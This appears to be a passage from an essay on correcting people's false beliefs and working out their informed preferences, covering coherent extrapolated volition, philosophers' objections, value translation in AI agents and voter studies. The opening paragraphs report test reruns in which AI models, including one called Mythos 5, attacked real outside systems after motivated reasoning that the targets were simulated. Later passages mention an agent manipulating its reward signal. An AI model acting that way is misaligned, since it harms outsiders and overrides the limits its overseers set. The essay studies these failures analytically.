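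For an agent like this, a belief error has to be defined by comparing rates. If Mythos 5 refrains in one rerun after a correction, that is weak evidence that the correction worked, because it would refrain 55 per cent of the time anyway. If the correction had no effect, the chance of it refraining in ten out of ten reruns would be about 0.25 per cent. A single transcript of good behaviour can also mislead. Anyone who had only the research model's original transcript would have thought that it reliably stopped when it recognised a real company. High variance doesn't excuse a model, since attacking outsiders 45 per cent of the time is a serious fault.

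### When the drive to finish produces the belief

The research model's reruns show why correcting a motivated belief may not help for long. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real, it read the evidence correctly and never tried to attack the targets in front of it. So by the definition used so far, its original attack on those targets was a belief error. But in every one of these reruns, the model then began searching for other targets that might be simulated. It was still trying to finish and had no way to give up, so it was likely to mistake another real system for a fake one. The overconfident manager in Heidhues and colleagues' model also keeps forming false beliefs, but his come from another false belief, while the research model's seem to come from its goal.

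If a value is producing the false belief, changing the value should change the belief, even if the agent learns nothing new about the world. Anthropic ran something close to this test by telling the research model that it could quit without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In reruns that started when its target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns, before it could persuade itself of anything. In reruns that started when it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The permission to quit gave the model no evidence about whether the internet was real, although it did mention a possible fault.

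Researchers can make a similar comparison by changing a model's training. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. Researchers later trained a copy of the model from midway through training on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The comparison used 12 test scenarios and one retrained copy, and the extra tasks may have taught the copy to weigh evidence better as well as to accept failure. But if the copy improved because it had a weaker drive to finish, then the model's motivation caused part of what looked like a factual mistake.

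## Working out what a person would want if better informed

When a false belief has led someone to choose badly, a helper can try to work out what they would have chosen without it. For Fred this takes one step, because he only needs to know which box holds the diamond. Most choices are less simple. Suppose Mia wants to be a vet and wrongly believes that vets spend nearly all their time curing animals. Anyone who wants to know what a better-informed Mia would choose has to decide:

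1. Which facts to give her. We could correct that one belief, or also tell her about careers she has never heard of.
2. How vividly to present them. She could read how many animals a vet puts down in a year, or stand in the room while it happens.
3. What else to improve. She may reason badly about the facts, or be squeamish and wish she weren't.
4. Whose verdict to accept. The better-informed Mia may want things for herself that wouldn't suit the Mia who has learned none of this.

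An *informed preference* is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. Most philosophers who have studied informed preferences hoped to use them to define what is good for a person. A helper may need them only as evidence of what would get the person what they already want, and several well-known objections to the definition don't apply to that use.

### From one corrected belief to a perfect forecast

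Bernard Williams, who came up with the petrol example, requires only that the agent has no false beliefs, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives a reason why it is hard to stop there. Cathy's mistaken beliefs keep her from wanting something that would make her better off. Dave, an unhappy loner, doesn't want a cat, because he has never thought that a cat would be good company. If Cathy is making a mistake, Dave seems to be making one too, although nothing he believes is false. Cases like his lead philosophers from correcting beliefs to supplying missing information, and then to supplying all of it.

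In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered a very demanding version, which defines a person's good as what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Mia would have to know what a vet's working life involves and feel in advance what it would be like to live it. Sidgwick did not adopt this definition in the end, but most later versions developed from it.

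In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt describes *cognitive psychotherapy*, a procedure that a real person could at least begin. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or rewards them. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. He uses only the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence. If the science of Mia's day were wrong about whether animals feel pain, her desires could pass his test and still rest on a false belief.

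Brandt's procedure can also remove desires that don't rest on a false belief. Suppose Mia has disliked dogs since one bit her when she was four, though she knows that most dogs are harmless. If reminding herself of this often enough would end the dislike, Brandt counts the dislike as irrational. The result depends on how her mind responds to repetition, so a prejudice that no amount of reminding would remove would count as rational.

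*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only so far as repetition "would actually diminish it". The book objects that this doesn't distinguish desires that would actually fade from those that conceivably would, because both are hypothetical. The objection seems hasty, since we can know that a dropped glass would break even though it could conceivably bounce. But it highlights how much we would need to know about Mia's psychology to predict the result.

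In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defines a person's *true preferences* as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. When he adds people's preferences together, he leaves out antisocial ones, even well-informed ones, such as those based on sadism or envy. A sadist may know exactly how much pain he causes, so leaving out his preference doesn't correct a false belief.

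### Asking the informed self for advice

Giving someone information changes their situation as well as their knowledge. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he wouldn't want to look inside the boxes, but looking could still help the real Fred, who doesn't know. Philosophers call the mistake of concluding otherwise the *conditional fallacy*. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the remedy that Peter Railton proposed in 1986. We imagine giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and call the resulting person A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. An informed Fred could then recommend that the real Fred look in the boxes.

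In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. This advice doesn't change Lonnie's deeper aim, since he wanted the milk partly to feel better.

Railton's adviser is less reassuring when the gap between the two selves is wide. A being with unlimited powers of thought might find Lonnie's ordinary life hardly worth living, or recommend a pursuit that Lonnie could never see the point of. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't reasonably want Lonnie to want something that it would be irrational for him to want, and that whether a want is rational depends on how he could have come by it. The advice is therefore limited to what the informed self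 could reliably convey. It could change what Lonnie wants to drink with one sentence about dehydration, but it could not convey a recommendation that makes sense only after fifty years of study.

This limit keeps the adviser close to the actual person, but it excludes facts that may matter greatly to how his life goes. Railton wants a person's good to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and to have some pull on that person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

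### What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his *decision* and the sense in which Fred wants box B his *volition*. He calls a procedure for working out someone's volition a *dynamic*. The ideal result would be what we would find if we gave a person new knowledge, had them think for a year, and checked their opinions after fifty years of growing up. An AI would try to predict that result without putting anyone through the process.

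*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies the idea to everyone at once. Yudkowsky defines it in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it clause by clause:

| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B | Beliefs |
| "Thought faster" | Someone sees a simpler way to reach a banana; also covers thinking more cleverly | Reasoning |
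| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Fred, who hopes to stop hating people, loses his hatred of Steve | Values |
| "Had grown up farther together" | People influence each other, instead of deciding "alone in a padded cell" | Beliefs and values |
| The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves options open | When to act |
| Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere" | The AI acts on strong agreement between people | Whose wishes to act on |
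| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | The AI ignores desires that a person would not want it to count | Which values count |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The dynamic can rewrite or replace itself | The procedure |

Only the "knew more" condition is mainly about correcting beliefs, and even new knowledge can give someone a new value. Sobel's example is a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste, even though they may have had no false belief about it.

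The clause about the people we wish we were goes far beyond correcting false beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. This person may have no false beliefs about any of these places. Fred's desire to kill Steve also comes from hatred, not from a false belief. Yudkowsky predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self, and suggests that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat this regret like the regret of opening the wrong box.

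But Fred's hatred and his wish to be rid of it are both desires of his, and it isn't obvious why a helper should side with the wish. The philosopher Michael Smith, whom Sobel cites, argues that Hume's followers have no reason to favour a desire about one's own desires over whichever desire is stronger. Fred's predicted horror doesn't settle the matter either, because if we weakened his conscience instead of his hatred, he might be just as scornful of his earlier scruples. A better reason to side with the wish is that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to live by that belief. This is good evidence of his values, and no fact about Steve or the boxes could replace it.

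### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation may not give a clear answer. Two of Yudkowsky's three measures of what can go wrong are *spread* and *muddle*. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that he might have the wrong box but would be indignant to find it empty.

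*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, where Yudkowsky puts Fred's decision to spare Steve, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Shemmer's limit would rule out long-distance advice, whereas Yudkowsky gives such advice less weight.

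Yudkowsky gives it less weight particularly as a reason for doing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our extrapolated selves, far more developed than we are now, would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make people fill their lives with them. To use invented numbers, if either policy would be worth 100 should the prediction prove right, its expected benefit is 80. Protecting existing cheesecakes might sacrifice only 1 unit of other value, so it would be well worth doing. Filling everyone's life with cheesecake might sacrifice 90, which is more than the expected benefit.

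He also argues that preventing one narrow kind of future takes less influence than steering humanity into one, because choosing one of a thousand possible futures rules out the other 999, while forbidding one leaves them open. He therefore proposes that the AI should need less agreement to act on a "no" than on a "yes". If spread and muddle are too great, it should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

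This caution makes sense only if leaving things alone does little harm. A mistaken veto on a malaria vaccine would lead to many deaths, even though it would only prevent something from happening. Whether a wish counts as a "no" also depends on how it is worded, since "don't let people die of malaria" is phrased as a "no" but calls for action.

Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused describing a pleasant world to live in with describing an *initial dynamic*, the procedure an AI would start with. He kept CEV as an initial dynamic, whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". People's extrapolated wishes might replace it with a constitution, a different procedure or nothing at all. A rule that favours "no" could make it too difficult to replace CEV, because a group that has to compromise on everything can hardly vote to stop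 compromising. Yudkowsky therefore moved the rule to the description of a pleasant world, and would allow it in the initial dynamic only if it didn't obstruct improvements.

The programmers would still have to choose the starting procedure, and a bad one might never correct itself. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a *Last Judge*, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge's horror may mean either that the extrapolation has failed or that it has found moral progress. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge would be needed.

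### Can one person take in all the facts?

Several philosophers doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that we can represent the same facts in many ways, and that a person's desires may depend on which we use. Mia could watch a film of an operation from the surgeon's side of the table, or one that stays with the frightened owner in the waiting room. One might make her want the job and the other put her off it. Both could be accurate and vivid, so we can't choose between them by following Brandt's instruction to present the facts vividly.

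Velleman's problem hardly affects Fred, who will ask for box B whether he reads where the diamond is or sees it in a photograph. But it can affect other choices, even when the facts are simple. A patient may accept an operation after hearing that 90 per cent of people survive it, and refuse after hearing that 10 per cent die. A helper could present the facts in several ways and rely on the patient's answer only if it stays the same. If the answer changes, the helper has found what Yudkowsky calls spread, and correcting the patient's beliefs will not remove it.

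Comparing whole lives raises a different difficulty, which Sobel illustrated in 1994 with the example of first kisses. A judge who wanted to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like couldn't try them in turn, because only the one she tried first would be a first kiss. Sobel considers making her forget each life before she tries the next. But she would have to recover all the memories at the end and compare the lives from a single point of view, and it isn't clear whose tastes she would then have.

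Connie Rosati (1995) argues that a person needs a certain character to appreciate a particular kind of life. Someone who loves solitude and someone who loves company would see a silent monastery differently even if they had the same information about it. To appreciate every life open to her, Mia would have to change so much that the preferences of the person she became might have little authority over her own. Don Loeb (1995) also doubts that anyone could have a perfect forecast of all the options. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, but thinks these problems remain serious.

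They matter much less for everyday corrections. The employees in Handel and Kolstad's study needed to know that both health plans covered the same doctors, which they could learn without living a second life. Even Mia may not need a perfect forecast. If she is choosing between two courses, she needs only enough information that learning more would not change her choice. We can often tell when she still needs to learn more, although we can rarely be certain that she knows enough.

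If an AI used a detailed enough model of Mia to predict her informed preferences, the model might itself be a person, created to answer a question. Yudkowsky would forbid such models, but he worries that the ban could bias the predictions or leave some questions unanswered. He hopes the wishes of a whole population will be easier to predict than those of an individual.

### Why consult the informed self at all?

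In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies preferring informed desires to actual ones. He compares desires to a watch, in a passage that Sobel quotes in his reply. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the watch is meant to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, new batteries could not make it more accurate. Similarly, Enoch argues, if some things are good for Mia whatever she wants, learning more may help her to want them. But if things are good for her because she wants them, learning more can't make her desires more accurate, and there seems to be no reason to set her present ones aside.

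Enoch thinks more plausible answers are not enough to justify appealing to informed desires, because many other theories could be built to give the same answers. He accepts that people usually gather information before trusting their desires, but thinks they do so because they assume some things are valuable independently of desire. He concedes that philosophers who propose to revise this assumption have a better case.

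Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the option is actually like. Someone with a mistaken picture of it wants "the option as it is falsely imagined to be". He compares the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between samples so that toothpaste or the previous flavour doesn't affect the next one. The organisers can design a good test without deciding which flavour ought to win. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

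Sobel's reply is convincing, but it supports only improvements that give a person a truer picture of the options. It supports cleansing someone's palate, but not giving her new taste buds. Making Fred less hateful doesn't give him a truer picture of killing Steve, so that part of CEV needs a separate defence. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't promise an accurate forecast.

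Enoch's argument causes little trouble for someone who only wants to correct Fred's belief about the boxes. Fred already wants the diamond, and its location doesn't depend on what he wants, so his choice of box can be inaccurate in the way a watch can. The helper must still put Fred's wish for the diamond ahead of his wish for box A. According to Sobel, Enoch demands a justification even for this. Fred's case easily provides one, because he wanted box A only to get the diamond.

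### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

If the aim is to make people wiser before consulting them, someone has to define wisdom. We can't ask which definition Mia would choose if she were wiser, because answering that would already require a definition. Yudkowsky suggests starting with improvements that don't require a definition, such as knowing more and thinking faster. We can ask which definition of wisdom Mia would choose with those improvements, then ask how the wiser Mia would refine it, and repeat, keeping track of how far each version has moved from the actual Mia.

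This avoids the circle but doesn't guarantee a single answer. Suppose Mia would care most about music if she spent a year with musicians and then a year with vets, but most about animals if the order were reversed. Both later Mias would have had the same experiences and could know the same facts. Each might also be glad of the order that produced her, so their approval doesn't help us choose. Asking the present Mia which order to use might not help either, if she has no opinion or would answer differently next week.

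We could still rely on what the two later Mias agree on. If neither would want to be a tax inspector, Mia has good reason to avoid becoming one. Where the two differ, Mia would make the choice herself under Yudkowsky's rule for spread. He also accepts that different starting procedures for CEV might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He says he doesn't mind as long as all of them lead somewhere good, but then "good" has to mean something other than whatever the procedure produces.

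Mia also doesn't have to accept the result. If she learned that fifty years of reflection would make her cruel, she might take this as a warning. Yudkowsky gives CEV "no moral authority" and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions if its output conflicted with them. But he would still let that output shape the world he lives in, so a person who disagreed with it might have little say in what happened.

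These difficulties concern improvements that can change what Mia cares about. They don't arise for Fred, who will ask for box B whichever box's contents he learns first, and we don't need to define wisdom to see that he was wrong about the diamond.

### Recent alternatives to extrapolation

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, share Yudkowsky's distrust of what people actually choose. They oppose training AI systems on observed human behaviour before release, partly because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. They mention a 2024 study in which the preferences people revealed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. They propose training AI on explicit axioms instead.

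In 2004, Yudkowsky rejected building an AI on a list of principles. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI built on ten commandments would disregard whatever the ten left out. For example, it might keep people safe by restricting their liberty. The people who wrote the list would also need some way to discover their mistakes.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) criticise CEV in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They call it "volitional all the way down" because its standard of correctness is still what people would want, which nobody can establish without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They want developers to train AI to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to people's differing values only inside those limits. Developers can already test accuracy and competence against facts and results.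 Kazeev and Phan add that CEV itself presupposes both, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

The two proposals could lead an AI to act differently when a lie would help someone. Suppose a patient will take her medicine reliably only if she overestimates how well it works. If extrapolated humanity approved of kind lies in such cases, an AI that followed CEV would lie to her. Kazeev and Phan would let the AI choose what to emphasise and when to say it, but never state a falsehood, whatever people would want.

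Their case for this limit is incomplete. They defend the limits mainly as means, arguing that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any set of goals. This doesn't explain why an AI should refuse to lie in the unusual case where a lie would serve the patient's goals better. They also say that the limits express what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is itself a small extrapolation.

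Kazeev and Phan encourage research on systems that learn what people would prefer "given accurate information about consequences", which is close to what Yudkowsky means by "knew more". They are more doubtful about asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. Their criticism of CEV is therefore mostly about how it would change people's values and the authority it would give to the result.

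In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky argued against proposals of this kind. When a correspondent objected that CEV might let a majority override individual rights, he answered that anyone who wrote a list of rights into the AI would be deciding for everyone else, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. Kazeev and Phan would publish their limits and let researchers, regulators and the people affected challenge them. This would make mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to decide which challenges were right. If they decided by asking what people would want after hearing the arguments, the limits would themselves depend on an extrapolation.

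## What happens to wishes when the beliefs under them are corrected

Fred's wish for box A disappears once he learns that the diamond is in box B, and he loses nothing he cared about. Other wishes respond differently when someone corrects the belief behind them:

| Kind of wish | Example | What the truth settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a means | A man wants a copper bracelet to relieve his arthritis, but it won't | He has no reason to want the bracelet | What would relieve it, which is another question of fact |
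| Conditional | A woman wants to fly home if her father is ill, but he is well | She has no reason to fly | Nothing |
| For something that doesn't exist | A priest wants to serve a god who isn't there | He can't have what he wants | What he should want instead, if anything |
| Formed through a false belief | Fred hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody, but there are no such beings | He will never be one | Whether he still wants to stop hating people |

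The last example, from Yudkowsky, is Fred, who grew up on islands where people believe in "celestial beings of pure energy". Fred needed that belief to form his wish to be free of hatred, but Yudkowsky supposes that the wish would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred realised that the beings were a myth.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people treat means and ends differently. When circumstances changed, people often kept a goal and changed how they pursued it. The paper also describes how a wish could outlast the belief that produced it. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak at first. A woman who takes up running to cure her asthma may love running by the time she learns that it isn't a cure.

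It can be hard to tell which kind of wish someone has. Suppose a woman wants a priest to bless her house, and there is no god to bless it. If she wanted to keep burglars out, a better lock would serve her. If she wanted only a real blessing, she will no longer want it once she learns the truth. If she wanted to honour her god, nothing can replace the blessing. And if she has come to love the ceremony, she may want it anyway. The false belief is the same each time, so a helper who corrects it still won't know what to do next. The woman may not know which wish she has either, because she has never had to separate them.

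### Values tangled up with false beliefs

Gene Ray, an American who ran a website called Time Cube, believed that every rotation of the Earth contains four simultaneous days and that educators were hiding this. In an early online discussion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a critic asked what would be left of Ray without his false beliefs, and answered "not much, probably". If someone's values and identity depend that heavily on a false theory, there may be no single correct account of what they would want without it.

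A broader version of this objection applies to everyone. Most goals rest on beliefs, which rest on further beliefs, so stripping them all away might leave only the biological drives that we share with other animals. But CEV would only replace false beliefs with true ones, so a mother whose beliefs about her children are true would lose nothing. The objection is harder to answer when a belief mixes fact with value, such as "my son is a good man", because someone then has to decide which part of it to correct.

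Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) argues that people's values and beliefs don't exist independently, so changing one can change the other. In its example, a colleague criticises someone's idea for a new tool. He likes the idea, partly because it is his own, and this makes the criticism hard for him to assess. The example shows that values can distort beliefs, but not that correcting all of a person's false beliefs would leave none of their values intact. Conjecture also says that people can separate values from beliefs with effort, though only locally and imperfectly.

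Even in Ray's case, the objection applies only to wishes that depended on his theory, such as making professors admit that it was true. Without the theory, he would presumably still have wanted food, company and respect. But he might also have wanted to teach real astronomy, to become famous for something else, or to give up teaching. If all of these are compatible with the facts, correcting his beliefs doesn't tell us which he would have chosen.

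### Carrying a value over

One reply is that we can often find something real for the old value to attach to. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this by imagining people who value warmth for its own sake. When they learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles, they could despair, thinking the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth was made of moving particles all along and go on valuing it. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, so that if one thing turns out to consist of another, we feel about the parts as we felt about the whole.

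The default works less well if a concept turns out to cover several things. If these people had also valued the "warmth" of chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether peppers and fireplaces were still valuable for the same reason. The default works even less well if a moral theory grew out of a factual mistake. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that caloric made warmth good. Since caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity, but Arbital suggests going back to what they felt about warmth before they adopted the theory.

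Arbital applies the same reasoning to someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants, and then concludes that there is no God. Suppose this person is Agnes, a nurse who cared for the dying because she thought God commanded it. She could mourn the loss for the rest of her life. She could look for the nearest thing to God and obey that. Or she could go back to the feelings that drew her to her faith, such as compassion, and ask what they move her to do now. Arbital presents the last option as the most appealing.

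This is an appeal to intuition, as Arbital acknowledges. Someone who settled on any of these responses would have no reason, by her own standards, to switch to another. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one who valued moving particles. The argument addresses people who haven't settled the question and don't want to end up valuing nothing.

It is also unclear how far back in a moral view's history an AI should correct mistakes. Arbital points out that Christian theology helped produce the movement against slavery, and that many people may have come to believe in equal rights because they believed God had created all souls equal. An AI that threw out every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might throw out equal rights. But if it kept every view it could reconcile with the facts, it would also keep many that are cruel or incoherent. Arbital doesn't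 choose between these policies, though it mentions the option of leaving the choice to someone like Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

Carrying values over gives a fairly clear answer for Agnes, since compassion would keep her at the bedside, but it may give none for Ray. If he had loved explaining things before he thought of the Time Cube, a helper could start from that. But if the theory had shaped most of what he cared about since, going back to his earlier values would mean discarding much of the man the helper was trying to help.

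### Leaving the question open

The other reply is that a helper doesn't have to work out what a corrected person would want. Under Yudkowsky's rule for spread, an AI would leave an unpredictable choice to the person. Someone could have shown Ray the evidence and let him decide what to teach, although his decision might have depended on who showed it to him and how.

Waiting isn't always possible. Suppose a man agreed to donate his organs, but his daughter wants nobody to touch his body for three days so that his soul can leave it. If there are no souls and she learned this, she might still want the delay out of respect for him, or she might not want it at all. Surgeons have only hours to act, so leaving the question open for three days would make the organs unusable, just as granting her wish would.

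The Time Cube argument therefore works against the claim that each person has exactly one informed wish about everything. CEV doesn't depend on that claim, since it acts only where predictable wishes agree. But if many people's deepest values are like Ray's wish to vindicate his theory, an AI following CEV would have to leave a great deal undecided.

### Translating a utility function

The same problem arises for an artificial agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its utility function no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological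 crisis*, where an ontology is a model of what exists. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a human example.

An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead of producing those effects. He proposes translating the utility function from the old model into the new one.

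His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The translation works as follows:

1. For each cell in the new model, assign probabilities to the old cells it might correspond to. Do the same in the other direction.
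2. Test the translation on each action. Start in a new cell, translate it into the old model, predict the result of the action there, and translate that result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then run the same test starting from the old model.
3. Also compare what the two models predict the agent will see.
4. Adjust the probabilities to make the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as possible.
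5. Give each new cell the average utility of the old cells it corresponds to, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, if *P*(*o* | *s*) is the probability that new cell *s* corresponds to old cell *o*,

*U*_new(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) × *U*_old(*o*)

De Blanc's program found the translation in the second column below. The third column gives the utilities for his agent, and the last gives those for a different agent, which valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

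| New cell | Corresponds to | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if each old step to the right added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc's agent will go to the right end of the longer corridor. In the old model, the right end was also the fourth cell. The method chooses the right end because the agent can see the ends of the corridor but can't count cells by looking. If the programmers had wanted the agent in the fourth cell, perhaps because there is a door beside it, the translated goal would be wrong. Williams's two descriptions of the gin drinker's desire likewise stop referring to the same thing once the drinker's false belief is corrected.

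The last column shows another arbitrary choice. In the old model, every step to the right was worth 1. Now the two middle steps are worth 0.5 each, and the outer ones are still worth 1. We could have spread the total evenly, at 0.75 per step. Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and each step costs it 0.7. With the translated utilities, walking to the right end gains 2 and costs 2.1, so the agent stays. With even steps, the walk gains 2.25, so it goes. We can't tell from the corridor's true length which of these agents has kept its original values.

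The measure of mismatch also reflects a choice to give errors about movement and errors about observations equal weight. The program searched from random starting points, found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes, and kept the best of ten runs. Even the best solution loses information. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 will certainly reach cell 4, but translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and cell 5 a probability of 50 per cent.

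Since the method uses only predictions, it can't account for discoveries that matter morally but change no prediction. Suppose an agent's old model contains one kind of insect, and its new model contains two that behave identically, though only one feels pain. The method will give both the same value. It also always produces a translation, even when the thing the agent valued doesn't exist. If an agent valued pleasing a god, and believed that it felt calm whenever the god was pleased, then after the translation it might value feeling calm. De Blanc describes his method as "ad-hoc" and says it would take too much computation for large models.

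Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist between two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different *latent variables*. These are quantities the agents infer and don't observe. Temperature, for example, should translate, because we can estimate it from any part of a gas in equilibrium, and once we know it, measuring one part tells us almost nothing more about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable meets conditions like these, it can be worked out, at least approximately, from the other agent's variables. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

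The result supports Arbital's treatment of heat better than its treatment of God. Two people who disagree about what heat is made of can still make the same everyday predictions about warm rooms. Someone who stops believing in a god who answers prayers makes different predictions than before, so the theorem doesn't apply. And even if a concept can be translated, the theorem doesn't imply that people who valued it should keep valuing it.

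### How informed voters would differ

Political scientists have estimated how much people's choices would change if they knew more. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed. He did this by comparing well-informed and poorly informed voters who were socially and demographically similar. If 60 per cent of well-informed nurses in their thirties vote Democratic, and 50 per cent of poorly informed ones do, his method assumes that information would raise the second figure to 60.

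Bartels estimated that full information would have changed a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. These changes partly cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than he estimated they would have with fully informed voters. He recalls in *How smart is the American voter?* that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

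These figures are predictions about people who never received the information. Well-informed nurses may also be more interested in politics or more confident, and teaching other nurses about politics wouldn't necessarily give them those traits. "Fully informed" describes someone who knows as much as the best-informed people in the survey, who may still hold false beliefs.

Information can also divide people. In surveys about President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut, better-informed Americans were overall more critical of it. But among conservatives and Republicans, the better informed were more supportive. If each group had learned more, the groups might have disagreed more.

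In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave some people specific facts instead of comparing people with different levels of general knowledge. In one experiment, he told a random half of the participants that crime had been falling, and they were less likely than the rest to want more spending on prisons. In another, learning how little of the federal budget went to foreign aid reduced support for cutting that aid. The facts had more effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, so general knowledge hadn't protected them from specific errors, but it seems to have helped them use the corrections. These results are consistent with people wanting the policies as a means to something else. Someone who wants more prisons to stop a rise in crime has less reason to want them if crime is falling.

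### Briefing people and asking again

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll* in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on more than 500 registered American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. The researchers also surveyed a control group that didn't take part.

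The participants' views moved much closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. That 39-point drop is far larger than Bartels's average of ten points, but the two aren't directly comparable. Bartels averaged over everyone's votes, while this is one of the most striking changes on a single policy.

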